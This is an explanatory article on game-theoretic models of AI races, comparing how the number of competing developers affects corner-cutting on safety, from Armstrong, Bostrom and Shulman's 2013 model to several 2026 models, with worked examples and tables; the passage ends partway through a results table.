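# Does the number of competing AI developers affect how far they cut corners on safety? Game-theoretic models and the record since 2023

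## What a model of an AI race contains

An AI race is a competition among organisations to build the most capable AI systems first. The competitors, called developers, are companies such as Anthropic, Google and OpenAI that work on frontier systems, the most capable in existence at a given time. A developer cuts corners when, to move faster, it takes fewer safety precautions than it would without rivals. Economists and AI researchers have built small mathematical models of the temptation to cut corners for about a decade, and they disagree about how it changes as the number of developers grows.

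The disagreement bears on policy. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argued for "pacing the frontier", which means keeping development slow enough for safety work to keep up. Critics answered that government intervention might mainly protect the companies already in front, according to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026). That protection would have some public benefit if a race with fewer developers is safer, but otherwise it would only harm the public.

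### The parts

A model of an AI race first specifies the players. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) allows any number of identical developers. Fudenberg and Koh's model has two, and they think their results might apply to the United States and China as well as to companies.

Each player then chooses between speed and precaution. Gan's developers divide their compute (chips, data centres and electricity) between serving customers, research that makes models more capable, and safety research. The safety share is fixed at 5 percent, so they choose only how much goes into capability. Speed is still dangerous because safety knowledge builds up month by month, and a faster developer reaches each level of capability with less of it. In Fudenberg and Koh's game, a developer picks any speed from zero (a pause) to one (flat out), while a safety threshold, which represents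 the state of alignment research or the readiness of institutions, rises at a steady rate between those two speeds. So in both models a developer can cut corners without cancelling any tests, by moving faster than the safety work.

Developers hurry to win a prize. The first to finish may be certain to win it, or may only have a better chance. Decisiveness measures how strongly a small lead raises the chance of winning. Gan's version ranges from a lottery, in which arriving early gives no advantage, to winner-take-all. At the setting Gan uses, a developer one year ahead of two rivals who are level with each other wins 55 percent of the time, compared with a third when all three are level. Fudenberg and Koh's model has no finishing line. Its developers collect profits continuously, and those profits rise with a developer's own capability and fall with its rival's.

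A model also includes the chance of disaster, which modellers usually write as a hazard, meaning the rate at which disaster occurs given that it has not happened yet. A hazard of 1 percent a month gives about an 11 percent chance of disaster over a year. Gan gives each developer's systems a separate hazard. Fudenberg and Koh use a hazard that depends only on the leader and is zero while the leader stays below the safety threshold.

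Finally, a model has to specify who suffers the disaster. In both of these models, it wipes out every developer's future profits, even those of a developer that took every precaution. This is shared harm, which Gan calls the "hazard externality". One developer's haste also damages others, so the hasty developer counts only part of the damage. Suppose three developers each have 100 at stake, and one of them can gain 2 by doing something that adds one percentage point to the chance of losing everything. It goes ahead because it expects to lose only 1, although the three together expect to lose 3. With five developers, the developers' joint expected loss is 5, but the hasty one still counts only its own 1 and none of the public's losses.

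Not every model has this rule. In the game in *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), two companies advance round by round. A safe choice moves a company 1 step and costs it something, while an unsafe choice moves it 1.5 steps. Unsafe choices build up the risk of a setback, but only a winner faces that risk, so a loser's unsafe choices hurt nobody in this game. A company has reason to hold back because it might win and then suffer a setback from its own unsafe choices.

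### Two small games

A modeller gets a prediction from these parts by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no player would gain by changing only its own choice. An equilibrium can be bad for every player, and this can happen with just two developers, A and B. Each developer chooses to be careful or hasty, and each cell below gives A's payoff and then B's.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
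|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| A is hasty | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B is careful, A scores 4 by being hasty and 3 by being careful. If B is hasty, A scores 2 by being hasty and 1 by being careful. A therefore does one point better by being hasty whatever B does. The same is true for B, so both are hasty and score 2 each, when they would have scored 3 each if both had been careful. This is the prisoner's dilemma. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) follows the usual attribution to Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the RAND Corporation, who in early 1950 had two colleagues play such a game a hundred times in a row. The story about prisoners came from the mathematician Albert Tucker.

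Now change one number. A developer that is hasty while its rival is careful gets 2.5 instead of 4.

| | B is careful | B is hasty |
|---|---|---|
| A is careful | 3, 3 | 1, 2.5 |
| A is hasty | 2.5, 1 | 2, 2 |

A developer facing a careful rival now gets 3 from care and 2.5 from haste, so it is an equilibrium for both to be careful. A developer facing a hasty rival still gets 2 from haste and 1 from care, so it is also an equilibrium for both to be hasty. Game theorists call this an assurance game, or a stag hunt. The economist Amartya Sen distinguished it from the many-player prisoner's dilemma in a paper on saving, *Isolation, Assurance and the Social Rate of Discount* (1967).

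In the assurance game, A's best choice depends on how likely it thinks B is to be careful. If A puts that probability at p, care is worth 1 + 2p and haste is worth 2 + 0.5p, so care is the better choice if p is above two-thirds. That threshold is harder to reach with more rivals. In Sen's version of the game, as *Isolation, Assurance and Rules* (Hammond, 2008) describes it, cooperating is the best reply only if all the others cooperate. Suppose A has four rivals, and a single hasty one does as much damage as a hasty B did. If A treats their choices as independent, it must be about 90 percent sure that each will be careful to be two-thirds sure that all four will.

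A shared disaster is one thing that could turn the 4 into 2.5. Suppose one developer's haste brings a disaster with probability d, two hasty developers run this risk twice over, and a disaster leaves everybody with nothing. With the prisoner's dilemma payoffs as the starting point, the lone hasty developer now expects 4 × (1 − d), which falls below 3 once d passes 25 percent and reaches 2.5 at 37.5 percent. The other payoffs that involve haste shrink as well, but haste remains the better reply to haste until d reaches 50 percent. Above that, care is best whatever the rival does. The same race is therefore a prisoner's dilemma when the danger is low, an assurance game when it is middling, and no dilemma when it is high. Fudenberg and Koh's much richer game has the same order, with only racing at low risk, racing or pacing at intermediate risk, and only pacing at high risk.

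The remedy depends on which game the developers are in. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, a developer gains by breaking a promise to be careful even if it trusts its rival completely, so something has to change the payoffs, such as a penalty of more than one point for haste. With that penalty, both developers would get 3 instead of 2. Pettit, in *The Prisoner's Dilemma and Social Theory*, uses the dilemma to ask whether people ought to welcome enforced cooperation. If the game is repeated with no fixed end, the threat never to cooperate again after one betrayal can also sustain cooperation, as John Nash noted in comments on Flood and Dresher's experiment. In the assurance game, a developer that trusts its rival has no wish to break the promise, but it lacks good evidence that the rival is keeping it too. For a high-risk race, where a firm wants to stop if and only if its rival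 stops, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) conclude in *Racing to Ruin* that "the problem is coordination, not competition".

It is hard to tell from what executives say which game they think they are playing. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. "I think so," he said, and Amodei said he would prefer that. *Racing to Ruin* opens with the exchange as a sign that each firm would slow down if its rivals did. But a developer in the prisoner's dilemma also prefers both sides being careful (a payoff of 3) to both being hasty (a payoff of 2). The games differ in whether a developer would stay careful once the others had committed to care. Hassabis came closer to answering that than Amodei, who went on to say that an enforceable agreement would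 be very hard to get, which sounds more like a worry about the dilemma.

### Patent races

Most elements of these models predate concern about AI. Around 1980, economists modelled invention as a race for a patent to learn whether an industry with many firms invents faster than one with few. In Loury's (1979) *Market Structure And Innovation*, several identical firms each pay a lump sum for research at the outset. A firm that spends more makes the discovery sooner on average, and the first to make it takes the whole prize. As more firms join, each spends less because its chance of winning has dropped, but the first discovery still comes earlier because their combined effort has grown.

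Lee and Wilde (1980), in *Market Structure And Innovation: A Reformulation*, changed how the firms pay. Besides any fixed cost, they pay for research as they go, until somebody makes the discovery. Now each firm speeds up when rivals join. Vickers (1985), in *Patent Races and Market Structure*, an Oxford thesis that sets the two models side by side, puts the contrast down to lump-sum against running costs. Running costs stop when the race ends, so a faster field makes a high rate of spending less of a burden. The size of the difference shows up in a simple case, with a prize worth 1, a cost equal to half the square of a firm's effort, no fixed cost in Lee and Wilde's version, and no discounting of the future:

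| | Effort per firm | Combined effort | Expected wait for the discovery |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loury, 2 firms | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Loury, 5 firms | 0.40 | 2.00 | 0.50 |
| Lee and Wilde, 2 firms | 0.67 | 1.33 | 0.75 |
| Lee and Wilde, 5 firms | 0.89 | 4.44 | 0.23 |

A firm in Lee and Wilde's race spends at a higher rate when it has more rivals, but the race ends so much sooner that the firm's expected total spending falls from 0.17 to 0.09.

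Dasgupta and Stiglitz (1980), in *Uncertainty, Industrial Structure, and the Speed of R&D*, also found that competition in research raises the level of innovation, and that it can push the speed of research past the social optimum. Even then, there was no consensus on the effect of the number of firms. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, built a model in which the total amount of research does not depend on how many firms there are.

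In 1983 Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues objected in *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* that models like Loury's do not really describe races, because past research has no effect on a firm's current chance of discovery and so no firm can pull ahead. If past research does improve a firm's chances, a tiny head start can make a rival give up, unless the rival can leapfrog the leader. The number of firms still racing can then be quite different from the number willing to enter.

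None of these models includes a disaster that harms every firm. A firm that lost a patent race lost only the patent. Haste wasted money on duplicated work, but it also brought the invention forward, which benefited society. When a disaster can hit everyone, a careful firm that loses the race can also lose its whole business to a rival's mistake, and the extra speed that seemed both good and bad in 1980 becomes a source of danger.

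### The question about numbers

The question is whether adding one developer, with all else fixed, raises the chance of disaster for the race as a whole. In Loury's model, each firm slowed down as the field grew, but the field still finished sooner, so a proof that every developer becomes a little more careful would not settle the question. We also need to specify what stays fixed, because a newcomer might bring its own chips or take them from the developers already racing.

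Researchers have given three answers. The first is that each added developer raises the risk, as in an early model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman and in the cases that Gan calculates. The second is that rivals who fear the same disaster can slow down together without anyone forcing them, which Fudenberg and Koh show for two rivals. The third is that competition can favour caution when safety is in developers' interest. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) lists liability and the benefits of reliable systems among the possible causes.

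## The first model: more teams, less safety

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford University, is the classic statement of the view that each added developer raises the risk. It models an AI race between "teams", which could be companies or national projects. The abstract of the journal version (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2016) includes a new caveat that any practical lesson depends on whether the results "persist in more realistic models and analysis".

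### The rules

In the model, n teams race to build the first AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and μ. Every value is equally likely, and one team's capability doesn't affect another's. Each team then chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Safety slows a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins.

The winner's AI works with probability s, the winner's safety level, and otherwise causes a disaster. A working AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − e to each losing team, where e is enmity. A disaster is worth 0 to everybody. If e is 0, a team does not care who succeeds, and if e is 1, a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

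The higher the ceiling μ, the more capability matters relative to skipping precautions. When μ is 1, the strongest possible team scores 0 if it takes every precaution, the same score as the weakest possible team taking none. When μ is 4, more than half of all pairs of teams differ in capability by more than one unit. In those pairs, the weaker team loses even if it takes no precautions and the stronger team takes all of them.

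Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium. They suggest that teams might reach it gradually, each reducing its precautions slightly in response to the others' reductions. They solve the game separately for teams that know nobody's capability, teams that know only their own, and teams that know everyone's.

### What each team chooses

In the **no-information** case, a team does not know even its own capability. "Racing to the Precipice" (2013) defended this assumption by arguing that AI organisations knew what resources they had, but not how hard AI was or which approach would lead to it.

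Suppose every team has settled on the same safety level s, and one of them considers trimming it by a tiny amount ε. Wherever its best rival happens to stand, the chance that this team is less than ε behind is ε/μ, because every capability is equally likely. So the trim raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning is worth s and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s, a difference of es, and the expected gain is es × ε/μ. The cost is that the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in that case it now has ε less safety. The expected cost is ε/n. In equilibrium the two are equal:

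s = μ/(en)

If μ is at least en, the formula gives 1 or more, and every team takes full precautions.

The number of teams affects only the expected harm to a team from cutting safety. A small cut raises a team's chance of winning by the same amount whether there are two teams or five. But the cut adds to the risk the team faces only if it wins, which happens half the time with two teams and a fifth of the time with five.

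The teams gain nothing by cutting safety, because they all cut it equally and each still wins with probability 1/n. With e = 1 and μ = 1, five teams end up at s = 0.2 with an expected payoff of 0.04 each, compared with 0.2 if they had all taken full precautions. But if the other four did take full precautions, the fifth would gain by cutting its own, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma rather than an assurance game.

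In the private-information case, each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals'. It needs a rule s(x) that gives a safety level for each possible capability. If all teams follow the same rule and stronger teams score higher, a team wins when all n − 1 rivals are weaker, which has probability (x/μ)ⁿ⁻¹.

A trim of ε lets the team overtake rivals slightly stronger than itself. Stronger teams spend part of their advantage on safety, so scores lie closer together than capabilities do, and the trim reaches rivals up to ε/(1 − s′(x)) stronger, where s′(x) is the slope of the rule. Setting the expected gain equal to the expected cost and cancelling leaves

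e(n − 1) × s(x) = x × (1 − s′(x))

A straight line through zero satisfies this equation:

s(x) = x/(en − e + 1)

A team takes full precautions if its capability is at least K, the denominator. Below K, the weaker a team is, the fewer precautions it takes. K rises by e with each added team, so a team with a given capability below K takes fewer precautions when there are more teams.

**Public information.** When everybody knows everybody's capability, the top team always wins, and the race comes down to the gap Δ between it and the runner-up. To overtake a leader with safety s, the runner-up must cut its own safety to s − Δ. Winning like that would be worth s − Δ, while standing aside is worth (1 − e)s. The runner-up is therefore tempted only if es is greater than Δ. The leader takes as much care as it can without tempting the runner-up:

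s = Δ/e

If the gap is at least e, the leader takes full precautions. If e is 0.5 and the gap is 0.2, the leader's safety is only 0.4 and the chance of disaster is 60 percent, even though the runner-up cannot win in equilibrium.

More teams fill up the range of capabilities, so the top two tend to be closer together. With n teams and a range of μ, the average gap between the top two is μ/(n + 1), which is a third of the range for two teams and a sixth for five. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) apply the model to firms in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* and note that the smaller gap makes firms invest less in safety.

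### The effect of adding teams

To get the overall chance of disaster, Armstrong and colleagues average over the capabilities that the teams might have. With K = en − e + 1, the results are:

| What teams know | Winner's safety, at most 1 | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(en) | 1 − μ/(en) if μ < en; otherwise 0 |
| Their own | x/K | 1 − nμ/((n + 1)K) if μ < K; otherwise Kⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) |
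| Everyone's | Δ/e | 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) if μ < e; otherwise 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) + (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ) |

These formulas give the following risks for fields of two, five and ten teams.

| Enmity e | Ceiling μ | Information | 2 teams | 5 teams | 10 teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | None | 50% | 80% | 90% |
| 1 | 1 | Private | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 1 | 1 | Public | 67% | 83% | 91% |
| 0.5 | 1 | None | 0% | 60% | 80% |
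| 0.5 | 1 | Private | 56% | 72% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 1 | Public | 42% | 67% | 82% |
| 0.5 | 4 | None | 0% | 0% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 4 | Private | 4.7% | 4.0% | 34% |
| 0.5 | 4 | Public | 12% | 27% | 44% |

Risk rises with the number of teams nearly everywhere in the table, but by uneven amounts. In the top row, the third team adds 17 percentage points and the tenth adds about one. If this model is right, going from two frontier developers to three affects risk far more than going from nine to ten.

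Without information, a race is safe as long as n is no larger than μ/e. With e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the limit is two teams, and adding a third raises the risk from zero to 33 percent. With μ = 4, the limit is eight teams. Extra teams increase the danger only beyond the limit, although Armstrong and colleagues write that they "strictly" increase it in this setting.

The no-information formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, so halving either one reduces the risk equally. Four teams with enmity 0.5 run the same risk as two with enmity 1. "Racing to the Precipice" suggests lowering enmity by building trust, sharing discoveries and agreeing on common aims. A pledge to share the winner's profits, which Bova and colleagues analyse, would have a similar effect.

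### When an extra team lowers the risk

Risk is lower with five teams than with two in only one row of the table, the one for private information with μ = 4. Armstrong and colleagues report this reversal, but summaries can easily omit it. In their own abstract, they leave it out and write only that extra teams "can" increase the danger. Bova and colleagues, who work mainly with public information, list a larger number of competitors among the factors that make a race more dangerous.

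The original paper's explanation is that only weak teams gamble when information is private, and a weak team is unlikely to come first in a large field. This is true of very weak teams. With μ = 4, the capability of the best team falls below 1.5 about 14 percent of the time when there are two teams, and less than 1 percent of the time when there are five.

But the definition of "weak" also changes. At this level of enmity, K is 1.5 with two teams and 3 with five, so some teams that would take full precautions in the small field gamble in the large one. The chance that the winner is a gambler rises from 14 to 24 percent. The larger field is still slightly safer because a gambling winner there is usually only a little below K and so gambles only a little. A gambling winner causes a disaster one time in three with two teams and one time in six with five. Multiplying the two chances gives the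 4.7 and 4.0 percent in the table.

The benefit does not last as the number of teams grows. The same formula gives a risk of 3.1 percent for three or four teams, 6.4 percent for six and 12.5 percent for seven. By seven teams, K has reached 4, the top of the range, and every team gambles. At ten teams the risk is 34 percent.

Armstrong and colleagues also say that when μ is low, extra teams "certainly" make things worse under private information, but by their formula extra teams can reduce the risk if enmity is very low. When μ is below K, the winner's average safety is the best team's average capability, nμ/(n + 1), divided by K. Adding a team raises both that capability and K, but K hardly rises when enmity is very low. With e = 0.05 and μ = 1, the risk falls from 37 percent with two teams to 31 percent with five. At μ = 1, a third team helps only if enmity is below one-seventh, a level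 at which companies would care too little about who won to be in much of a race.

So the exception holds only for a modest number of teams that don't know one another's capabilities, and only if rushing gains them little or they hardly mind losing. AI companies can at least try out the models their rivals have released, and the exception disappears once capabilities are fully public.

### How much depends on the assumptions

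These percentages are based on the assumption that a team with no precautions is certain to cause a disaster, so they are not forecasts. The effect of adding teams is also sensitive to that assumption. Suppose instead that a team with no precautions would cause a disaster only half the time, with everything else unchanged. Cutting safety by a given amount then adds only half as much risk. With no information, e = 1 and μ = 1, even two teams drop every precaution. The risk is 50 percent whether there are two, five or ten teams, because none of them has any precautions left to cut. In this model, adding teams raises the risk only if the existing teams are still taking some precautions.

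A disaster also harms every team equally because, as Bova and colleagues point out, the model gives them all a payoff of zero. They note that a complete ban on the technology after an accident could have that effect on firms. If a disaster instead ruined only the winner, the losers would keep their 1 − e even after a disaster, so letting a rival go first would be more attractive. The no-information equilibrium would become s = 1 − e + μ/n, again up to a maximum of 1. With five teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 1, the risk of disaster would be 30 percent instead of 60. Adding teams would still reduce safety, but never below 1 − e.

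The model also assumes that the losers' safety does not matter, which makes it seem too optimistic about large fields. A footnote in the original paper defends this assumption by saying that a careless team whose disastrous AI arrives first has, by definition, won. That covers the first team, but not those that release their own systems a few months later. This is the weakest part of the model when applied to companies, because several of them sell frontier systems at the same time.

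The exception for private information depends on the assumption that only the winner's AI can cause a disaster. In the case where five teams looked slightly safer than two, suppose instead that every team releases its AI, the systems fail independently, and any one failure is a disaster for all. If the teams behave as before, the risk is 34 percent with two teams and 90 percent with five. Weak teams that gambled and lost were harmless in the original model, but here they account for most of the risk. Teams would not behave exactly as before under the new rules, but there is little reason to expect them to be more careful. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, modeled two states that adjust their choices, and found that the race gets more dangerous the more the loser's safety counts relative to the winner's. Safety is then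 a public good, and each state relies partly on the other to provide it.

Emery-Xu and colleagues also object to the assumption that the highest score always wins. Under that rule even a tiny lead wins everything, which gives rivals the strongest possible reason to cut corners on safety. In the model Emery-Xu and colleagues propose, a lead only improves the odds, by an amount that depends on decisiveness. At a decisiveness of 10, for example, a lead of 0.01 gives a state a 52.5 percent chance of winning and a lead of 0.1 gives it 73 percent, while in the original model both leads give 100 percent. They find that more decisive races are usually more dangerous, so the model by Armstrong and colleagues is close to the worst case. This is a reason to distrust the levels of risk in the table more than the direction of the trend. Emery-Xu and colleagues still find that safety falls as the number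 of states rises, at least when no state knows its own capability.

There also may not be a single winner. *Against racing to AGI* (2025), which is about states, argues that the first to build highly capable AI would not obviously gain a decisive advantage over the rest. The model can partly account for this through low enmity, which means that second place is still worth having. But it cannot represent a market in which companies keep overtaking each other, because it ends when the first AI is built.

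In the model, every pair of teams has the same enmity. Armstrong and colleagues mention varying it as a possible refinement, which is easy to do in the public setting. A team that is a distance Δ behind the leader is tempted to cut corners whenever its own enmity times s, the leader's safety level, exceeds Δ. The leader therefore has to keep s low enough that no rival is tempted. Suppose the runner-up is 0.2 behind and has an enmity of 0.4. The leader can then keep a safety level of 0.5. If a newcomer enters in third place, 0.3 behind and with an enmity of 0.9, the leader has to come down to 0.33. If the newcomer's enmity were also 0.4, the leader could stay at 0.5. Which developer joins the race can therefore matter more than how many there already are.

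The model's most consequential assumption may be that each team chooses only once, so no team can reward a rival's restraint or threaten to speed up if a rival does. Fudenberg and Koh class the model among static games with once-and-for-all decisions, whereas firms in their own model can change speed at any time. Armstrong and colleagues describe the path to equilibrium as a ratchet, in which teams watch each other and cut safety a little more each time. But teams that can do this could also respond when a rival slows down, which the model doesn't allow.

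In the public setting, extra teams add risk by making the race closer. Time also complicates this link between closeness and risk. *Safety Not Guaranteed*, by Eoghan Stafford, Robert Trager and Allan Dafoe, models two states that can wait for better knowledge before they deploy a risky technology. According to Emery-Xu and colleagues, a wider gap in that model means less risk when enmity is low, as in Armstrong and colleagues' model, but more risk when enmity is high. If that holds for companies, a newcomer that closes the gap between bitter rivals could make the race safer.

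### Merging teams

Armstrong and colleagues conclude that the most helpful way to change the number of teams would be to encourage mergers. In their view, splitting teams up would help only in the narrow conditions of the private-information exception, and someone would have to ensure that the separated teams did not remember each other's capabilities.

In the model, a merger means a race with one fewer team, and the remaining teams draw their capabilities afresh. Real mergers happen between companies with known places in the race, so the effect on risk depends heavily on which ones merge. With five teams, public information, e = 1 and μ = 1, the risk is 83 percent. If the top two merge and the new team is as capable as the old leader, its closest rival is the team that used to be third, so the average gap doubles and the risk falls to 67 percent. If the bottom two merge and are still behind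 the runner-up, the gap at the top does not change and the risk stays at 83 percent. If the runner-up buys a smaller team and moves closer to the leader, the leader has to cut its precautions and the risk rises. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, are accordingly more guarded, and say that consolidation can improve welfare in some environments.

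## The 2026 models: why each added developer speeds up the rest

Armstrong and colleagues simply assumed that precautions slow a team down. In the model by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, precautions slow a firm down because speed and safety draw on the same scarce resources. Firms race to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. A firm that spends more on speed is more likely to arrive first but has less left for making the result safe.

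The main finding is that splitting the industry among more firms raises both its combined speed and the chance that AGI causes a disaster once it arrives. The industry's total resources, such as chips and engineers, stay the same when a firm is added, so the added danger comes entirely from how firms use them.

### Splitting a fixed pool

An earlier version of *Existential Risk and the AGI Race* (Dziuda and Bueno de Mesquita, 2026), presented as a seminar paper, shows the mechanism. Finishing times are random, and the chance of disaster depends on the winner's ratio of speed to safety. A disaster badly harms every firm; otherwise the winner takes a prize. More rivals affect a firm in two opposing ways. It has fewer resources and less influence over who wins, so it has less reason to hurry. But its own haste can cause a disaster only if it wins, which is also less likely, so it has less reason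 to be careful. The second effect also drove the no-information race in the model by Armstrong and colleagues.

A much simpler race than theirs shows how the two effects can combine. Suppose n firms split a pool of 100 units equally, and each firm's chance of winning is proportional to what it spends on speed. The chance that a firm's AI causes a disaster equals the share of its budget that the firm spends on speed. A safe win is worth 1 to the winner, and every firm loses 1 if there is a disaster.

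If every firm puts a share s into speed, and one of them adds a tiny amount ε to its share, its chance of winning rises by (ε/ns)(1 − 1/n). A win is safe with probability 1 − s. Against that, the firm would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and that win is now riskier by ε, with both the prize of 1 and the loss of 1 at stake. The expected cost is 2ε/n. In equilibrium the gain equals the cost:

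s = (n − 1)/(3n − 1)

As the number of developers, n, grows, a developer's influence over who wins and its chance of suffering the consequences of its own haste shrink in proportion, so the two effects cancel. The remaining factor, 1 − 1/n, is the chance that another developer would have won, and it increases with n.

| Firms | Share spent on speed, and chance of disaster | Speed of each firm | Combined speed | Expected payoff per firm | Payoff to a firm that quits |
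|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 20% | 10.0 | 20 | 0.20 | −0.20 |
| 3 | 25% | 8.3 | 25 | 0.00 | −0.25 |
| 5 | 29% | 5.7 | 29 | −0.14 | −0.29 |
| 10 | 31% | 3.1 | 31 | −0.24 | −0.31 |

When more firms compete, each one is slower, as in Loury's patent race, because it has a smaller budget. But each is also less careful with that budget, and the field as a whole finishes sooner.

The last two columns illustrate another result of the full model. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues find that above a critical number of firms, they race even though reaching AGI has negative expected value for them. In the example, that number is three. With five firms, each expects to lose 0.14 by racing, but one that quit while the others carried on would expect to lose 0.29, since it would give up its chance of the prize and still suffer any disaster. Wioletta Dziuda explains in a summary by UChicago Harris (2026),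 the public policy school where two of the three economists work, that firms face the disaster whether they are in the market or not, so "they may as well participate and hope to be the one that wins."

Giving every firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but it makes AGI safer when there are fewer firms than the critical number and more dangerous when there are more. The same happens in the small example if firms discount the future at 20 percent a year and a firm that spent everything on speed would take a year on average. Doubling every firm's budget then lowers the chance of disaster from 22.1 to 21.4 percent with two firms, leaves it at 25 percent with three, and raises it from 28.0 to 28.2 percent with five. These changes are tiny, but the reason the effect reverses is fairly general. A bigger budget brings the end of the race closer, which gives a firm that expects to gain from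 it more to lose by building an unsafe system, and a firm that expects a loss less reason to be careful.

So a cap on computing power could backfire in an industry with only a few developers. Dziuda suggests combining limits on the number of competitors with support for those that remain, so that they have the resources for both safety and capability. In the model, a newcomer can also reduce the danger. According to UChicago Harris, a government-backed developer that puts safety ahead of speed could make its private rivals more cautious. As in the older model with unequal enmity, the danger depends on who joins as well as how many join.

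### A disaster that staying out does not prevent

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) is mainly about rivals who race even though they expect a net loss from racing. Tan modeled two states, with the United States and China in mind, but the logic applies to any two rivals who would suffer the same disaster.

Suppose AGI is worth W if it works safely, which it does with probability q. If it doesn't, everybody loses D. The first to deploy pays a cost I, and the second gets a share S of the value. Their expected payoffs are:

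- first: (1 − S)qW − (1 − q)D − I
- second: SqW − (1 − q)D

The expected loss from disaster, (1 − q)D, is the same in both lines, so it drops out of the comparison between going first and going second. Going first is better whenever W is above I/((1 − 2S)q), however large D is. For the first player to break even, W has to be above (I + (1 − q)D)/((1 − S)q), which depends on D. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region", where a player deploys at an expected loss because its rival would otherwise deploy.

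If AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe, deployment costs 10, a disaster costs each player 200 and second place earns nothing, then going first is better than going second when AGI is worth more than 12.5. But the first player breaks even only when AGI is worth 62.5. If it is worth 40, the first player expects to lose 18 and the second expects to lose 40. Doubling the cost of a disaster raises the break-even point to 112.5 but leaves the 12.5 threshold unchanged.

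Players make this worse when they believe they are more careful than their rivals. If a player thinks its own AGI has an 80 percent chance of being safe and its rival's only 77 percent, going first also lowers the chance of disaster by three percentage points. In the example, that reduction is worth 6, and the threshold for deploying falls from 12.5 to 5. The more such a player fears disaster, the more eager it is to go first. Tan sees this reasoning in public statements by Amodei, Elon Musk of xAI and Sam Altman of OpenAI.

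The comparison should also include the case in which nobody deploys, where both players in the example would get 0 rather than lose 18 or 40. Tan argues that the race is already under way and a player has to treat its rival's acceleration as given. That may be right about the last days of a race, but it assumes that restraint is impossible. Tan reports that in a RAND Corporation model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, which starts before the race begins, mutual restraint can be stable once the harm from a disaster exceeds the advantage of going first.

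The number of players also matters less in Tan's model than it may seem to. The disaster cancels out completely with two players, as it does with ten, and if the winner takes everything, a third player doesn't lower the threshold for deploying. Each added player does increase the loss that the first one ignores. Sharing the prize would help, because it makes second place more attractive. In the example, the first player would wait until deployment was worthwhile for the two together only if the second received at least 44 percent of the value.

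### The value of a month

In Tan's model a player can only deploy or wait, but in Gan's each developer chooses how fast to go, and so how much danger it adds. This makes it possible to measure how much each motive speeds a developer up.

The model covers a "takeoff period" that begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. This period lasts 18 months at full speed. Each developer doubles its compute every six months and puts a constant share of it into capability research. That share is at most 95 percent, because 5 percent always goes to safety.

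Going more slowly gives safety knowledge more time to build up. In Gan's calibration, a year of safety research cuts the hazard at every later level to about 36 percent of what it would have been. But going more slowly also keeps dangerous systems in use for longer. Gan defines the value of a month, V, as the net reduction in cumulative hazard (the sum of the monthly hazards) from one more month of delay.

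At full speed, the extra knowledge from a month's delay removes 10.8 percentage points of cumulative hazard and the longer exposure adds 2.6, so the net reduction, V, is about 8.3 points (the figures are rounded). If the whole industry took one month longer, the chance of disaster would fall from 75 percent to about 73. Each further month reduces the hazard by less, because a slower industry has less hazard left to remove.

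A group of developers acting together would accept a month's delay if V were at least r, the cost of waiting a month for future profits. Gan sets r at 0.25 percent a month, or 3 percent a year. The calculation is different for a developer acting alone. With three equal developers, it goes as follows.

1. Arriving a month earlier raises its chance of winning the commercial prize from 33.3 to 35 percent, an improvement of one-twentieth. The prize is half of what it has at stake, so this is worth 2.5 percent of its stake.
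2. Receiving its profits a month earlier is worth another 0.25 percent, making 2.75 percent in total.
3. A month's delay by this developer alone removes only a third of the hazard that a delay by all three would remove. So it accepts the delay only if V/3 is at least 2.75 percent, which means that V has to be at least 8.25 percent.

For N developers, each stops speeding up where

V = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

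Here κ is decisiveness, which Gan sets at 0.075 a month, so each month of lead multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by about 1.08. π is the prize's share of the industry's total value, which is one half with three developers. The right-hand side is a hurdle, the reduction in hazard a developer demands before accepting another month of delay.

With three developers, the hurdle of 8.25 percent consists of 0.25 for discounting, 0.50 for shared harm and 7.5 for the contest over the prize. Shared harm adds only 0.50 directly, but it also multiplies the effect of the contest. If developers counted all the hazard that their own research adds but still competed for the prize, the hurdle would drop to 2.75 percent. If a lottery awarded the prize and developers still ignored the harm to others, it would drop to 0.75 percent. Racing at full speed requires both motives. Removing the contest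 first eliminates 91 percent of the difference in risk between racing and acting together, but only 39 percent if developers already count the harm to others.

### Two, three and four developers

Adding a developer raises the hurdle twice over. Each developer now counts a smaller fraction of the harm, and it has one more rival from whom it could win the prize. These are the results for each arrangement:

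| Arrangement | Hurdle, % a month | Compute for capability research | Takeoff period | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common rule for all | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |
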